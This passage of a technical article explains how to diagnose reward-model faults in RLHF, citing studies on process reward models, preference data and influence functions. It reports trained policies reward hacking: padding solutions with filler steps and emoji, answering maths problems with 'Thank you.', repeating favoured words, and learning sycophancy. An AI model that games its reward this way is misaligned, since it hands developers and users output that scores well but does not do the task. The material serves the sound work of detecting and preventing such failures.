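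Someone would still have had to flag "goblin" as a problem, and it is a reasonable word to find on the list for a reward that encourages playful language. OpenAI itself says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was repetition across conversations, which a score for one response can't measure. Even a sound reward might give a good metaphor a small bonus, and a policy could learn to use that metaphor everywhere.

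Counting words in the output of successive models detects this kind of repetition directly, and OpenAI's 175% figure came from such a count. Token-by-token reward increments would be more useful as a second step, to find out which of the increasingly common words raise the reward.

Token-by-token scores could not have explained the spread of "goblin" to settings where OpenAI did not apply the Nerdy reward. They also would not have revealed habits that GPT-5.5 picked up by imitating examples. If OpenAI had kept refitting the prefix scores to the policy, the gain in score at "goblin" would have shrunk as the word became easier to predict.

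### When every step earns points

Researchers have trained policies on math problems using a process reward model, a network that scores partial solutions step by step. They recorded what went wrong during this training.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned up to 1 point. To label steps for the process reward model, they had a larger language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A pointless step can easily pass this test, because the model that continues the solution can ignore it.

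The policy learned to write pointless steps. Six filler steps at 0.9 points each score more than a correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy began with "Understand pattern." (0.98) and "Find known numbers." (0.97), then went on to write steps of one word or an emoji. The later steps scored 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

These are the accuracies on MATH, the set of competition problems:

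| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and score differences | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and clipped score differences | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure is from after the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell further later. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so an ordinary step scores zero and a bad step gets a negative score.

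Rewarding the policy for the change in score at each step removes the incentive to add filler. Suppose a solution has a score of 0.9, and the policy adds ten filler steps that leave it at 0.9. If the reward for each step is its score, the filler adds $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ points. If the reward is the change in score, each filler step adds $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$.

Gao and colleagues take the difference the other way round. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the *next* step, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns only the reward for a correct answer. If $r_k$ is the score after step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to

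$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

plus the reward for the answer. The number of later steps makes no difference. But these rewards would mislead anyone who read them as increments. If a good step scores 0.9 and the mistake after it scores 0.2, the good step earns +0.7 under this rule, whereas the increment is -0.7 and falls on the mistake.

The differences mainly prevented damage. They improved on the simple reward for a correct answer by only 0.1 percentage points without clipping and by 0.9 with it.

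### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general principle in 1999. Their potential-based shaping gives every situation a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each action. They proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged. A policy that returns to the same situation also returns to the same potential, so it gains no net reward from these additions.

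Increments have this form. In the usual set-up for training on a reward model, only the last token earns anything, namely the final score $r_K$. Let the potential be the prefix score, and set it to zero once the response is complete. Each earlier token then earns $r_k - r_{k-1}$, and the last token earns

$$r_K + (0 - r_{K-1}) = r_K - r_{K-1}$$

These are RED's increments. For any given prompt, their sum differs from the final score only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

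Rewarding the change in score at each token preserves any error in the final score. If padding raises the final score by one point, a padded response still earns one point more in total. This form of reward shaping removes only the extra incentive that comes from adding up the scores at each token.

The filler steps also show a limit of increments as a diagnostic tool. A developer who looked at ten increments of zero would see nothing unusual, although the policy was earning 9 points from those steps. The fault was in the rule that added the scores, and finding it requires looking at the rewards the policy received. The increments would have shown the later nonsense, since the process reward model's score must have fallen between "Solve." (0.93) and the emoji (0.20). The training rule still rewarded the nonsense despite the lower score.

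### "Thank you." as a solution

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a better process reward model, trained on hand-labeled steps. It reached an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 44.9 for Nikulkov's coherent mathematical model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the better model's scores still collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

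In one example, a response opens with three planning steps, which score well, followed by six solution steps, some of which are wrong and score negatively. Training on the sum of the step scores makes planning more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. The policy can therefore raise its reward by planning without ever solving anything.

Cheng and colleagues instead let the worst step determine the value of the whole response, so adding filler couldn't raise it. Average accuracy reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on checked answers alone. At training step 270, however, reward hacking returned, and the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model's causal mask hides later tokens, so the model scored these responses as steps in a solution that might continue.

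Rewarding the change in score at each token wouldn't have helped here. If "Thank you." scores 0.9 and the response ends there, the changes add up to 0.9 minus the starting value, so the policy is still rewarded based on a wrong final score. A reward model that gives its final score at an end token has the information that the response is over, but it must also have learned that such a response is worthless.

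Outside information did help. When Cheng and colleagues supplied checked answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, training remained stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%.

Training can fail quickly even when answers are checked. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the policy began at step 361 to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed by step 365. The process reward model did not detect the repetition, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the absence of such text from its training data. They saved a copy of the policy every 50 steps, so a developer who examined increments only on the saved copies could have missed the change until after training had collapsed.

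A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists reasoning without solving the problem, very short solutions and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

### From a suspicious phrase to the training pairs

Once edits have confirmed that a reward model favours a phrase, the next step is to check whether it learned this from the preference data. The quickest test is to take the pairs in which only one response contains the phrase and count how often that response was preferred. If it was preferred in 300 of 400 such pairs, the labels favour the phrase, and a reward model trained on them would likely learn to favour it too. If it was preferred in about 200, the cause is probably elsewhere.

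The count can mislead when the phrase tends to occur in longer or better answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, correct for length with a regression:

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ measures how much more of a property the first response has than the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta$ means annotators tend to choose the response with more of the property when the lengths are equal.

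They don't choose the properties in advance. For each of seven preference datasets, they train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences between paired responses, and have GPT-5 describe what each feature responds to. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | -31 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
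| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | -34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

A developer who saw a reward model's score fall at "I'm not sure" could find a likely source in the third row. Movva and colleagues warn that this preference could lead to reward hacking, because a policy may learn to avoid all expressions of doubt instead of learning to be helpful.

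On average, the features achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting the labels, so reward models learn a good deal from the pairs that the features miss. With only 32 features per dataset, a rare word such as "goblin" would probably not get its own feature, so a developer would have to count it directly. The results are also correlations, but as Movva and colleagues point out, a reward model can learn a property even if it didn't cause the annotators' choices.

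*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) is an earlier method that uses language models to turn preference data into written principles. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it found fewer statistically significant preferences and missed the LMArena votes against refusals.

### Ranking training pairs by influence

Counting requires a phrase or property to count. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate what would happen to some measure of a network's behaviour if one training example had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For a training pair $d_i$, they compute

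$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{val}^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

The right-hand gradient, $\nabla \ell(d_i)$, gives the direction in which the pair pushes the network's weights. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated change in the weights. The left-hand gradient converts this change into a change in the loss on a validation set, a small collection of pairs with trusted labels. A large positive value means that the pair makes the reward model worse at predicting those labels.

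Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is not feasible for a large network, so Min and colleagues use an approximation and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence values then took about a minute and a half.

They tested the method on labelling errors they had introduced deliberately. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second set, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, the one that flattered or agreed with the user. They then trained Llama-3-8B reward models on the altered data and ranked the pairs by influence. For the length test, the trusted pairs were ones in which the shorter response was preferred.

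A flipped pair ranked above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the simpler scoring methods, based on the reward model's confidence, reached 62% and 59%. The ranking is useful, but it would produce many false alarms. Catching 80% of the length flips would also flag 34% of the other pairs, so a developer would have to read about 5,500 pairs to find some 790 flips, or one in seven.

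Labeling errors were more common among the highest-ranked pairs than in a random sample. Min and colleagues also ranked the original dataset, without any deliberately flipped labels, and had people check the labels of the top 100 pairs. The reviewers judged 47 labels wrong and 38 correct, and considered the other 15 pairs ties. Among 100 random pairs, 13 labels were wrong.

To see whether corrections help, Min and colleagues went back to the altered datasets, flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on validation pairs with different kinds of winner. In the second row, they had flipped one and a half times as many labels as they had originally corrupted:

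| Training labels | Shorter | Longer | Less sycophantic | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| After correction | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original dataset | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

The correction raised accuracy on the type of pair it targeted and lowered it on the opposite type, much as developers of released reward models seem to have overcorrected for length. The gains are also less convincing because the same validation pairs were used both to choose which labels to flip and to measure the improvement. In the length experiment, pairs with shorter winners and pairs with longer winners make up the whole validation split. Weighting the two accuracies by the number of pairs gives an overall accuracy of 47% before the correction and 49% after it. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, so either these reward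 models had learned very little or the published figures contain an error.

The ranking reflects the preferences in the validation set. If the winning answers in that set are concise, any pair with a long winner looks suspicious, even when the long answer deserved to win. Using trusted pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, reduced the detection figure for length from 80% to 62%. However, 50 well-chosen pairs were enough for accurate detection.

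A developer could use a suspicious increment to choose the missing target. The formula works for any single number that depends on the network's weights, so the developer could replace the validation loss with the score gap between a response that contains "goblin" and the same response with a plainer word. The pairs with the largest positive values would be those that widened the gap most. The increment itself could also be the target, but the gap in final scores is safer because an increment also depends on how predictable the word was. Min and colleagues tested neither version.

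### Mistakes and real preferences

Before flipping a label, a developer should know whether the annotator made a mistake. The clearest case in which many annotators did not is the votes against refusals on LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from two language models. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly voted for the less safe response. They chose the answer they wanted and would probably vote the same way if asked again.

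A reward model trained on these votes accurately reflects its annotators' preferences but is unsuitable for a developer who wants safe answers. One such model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, chose the right response on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Flipping the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the benchmark. The flips replaced the users' standard with the developer's, so whether to make them depends on what the reward model is for.

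In a coherent version of this model, the reward score might drop at "I can't help with that". A safety team would rightly consider the drop unexpected, but would find no careless annotators if it looked for them.

Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, which records who labeled each pair, annotators on average strongly prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. A ranking by influence could flag this minority's labels as harmful if the validation set came from the majority. Multiple labels from the same person help distinguish mistakes from personal taste. A mistake should disappear when the person judges the pair again, while a taste should recur across their other choices.

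A reward model can also learn the wrong preference from correct labels. Annotators in the same dataset strongly disfavored responses that discuss sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the subject was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize the subject even when users ask about it. Relabeling the pairs would introduce errors, so the developer needs new pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the response that discusses it is preferred.

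Developers often combine several datasets, which can keep a data fault from showing up in token-by-token score changes. HH-RLHF's annotators prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's users vote against refusals. A reward model trained on both might change its score very little at a refusal because the two preferences partly cancel. The developer would have to decide which standard to keep before changing any labels.
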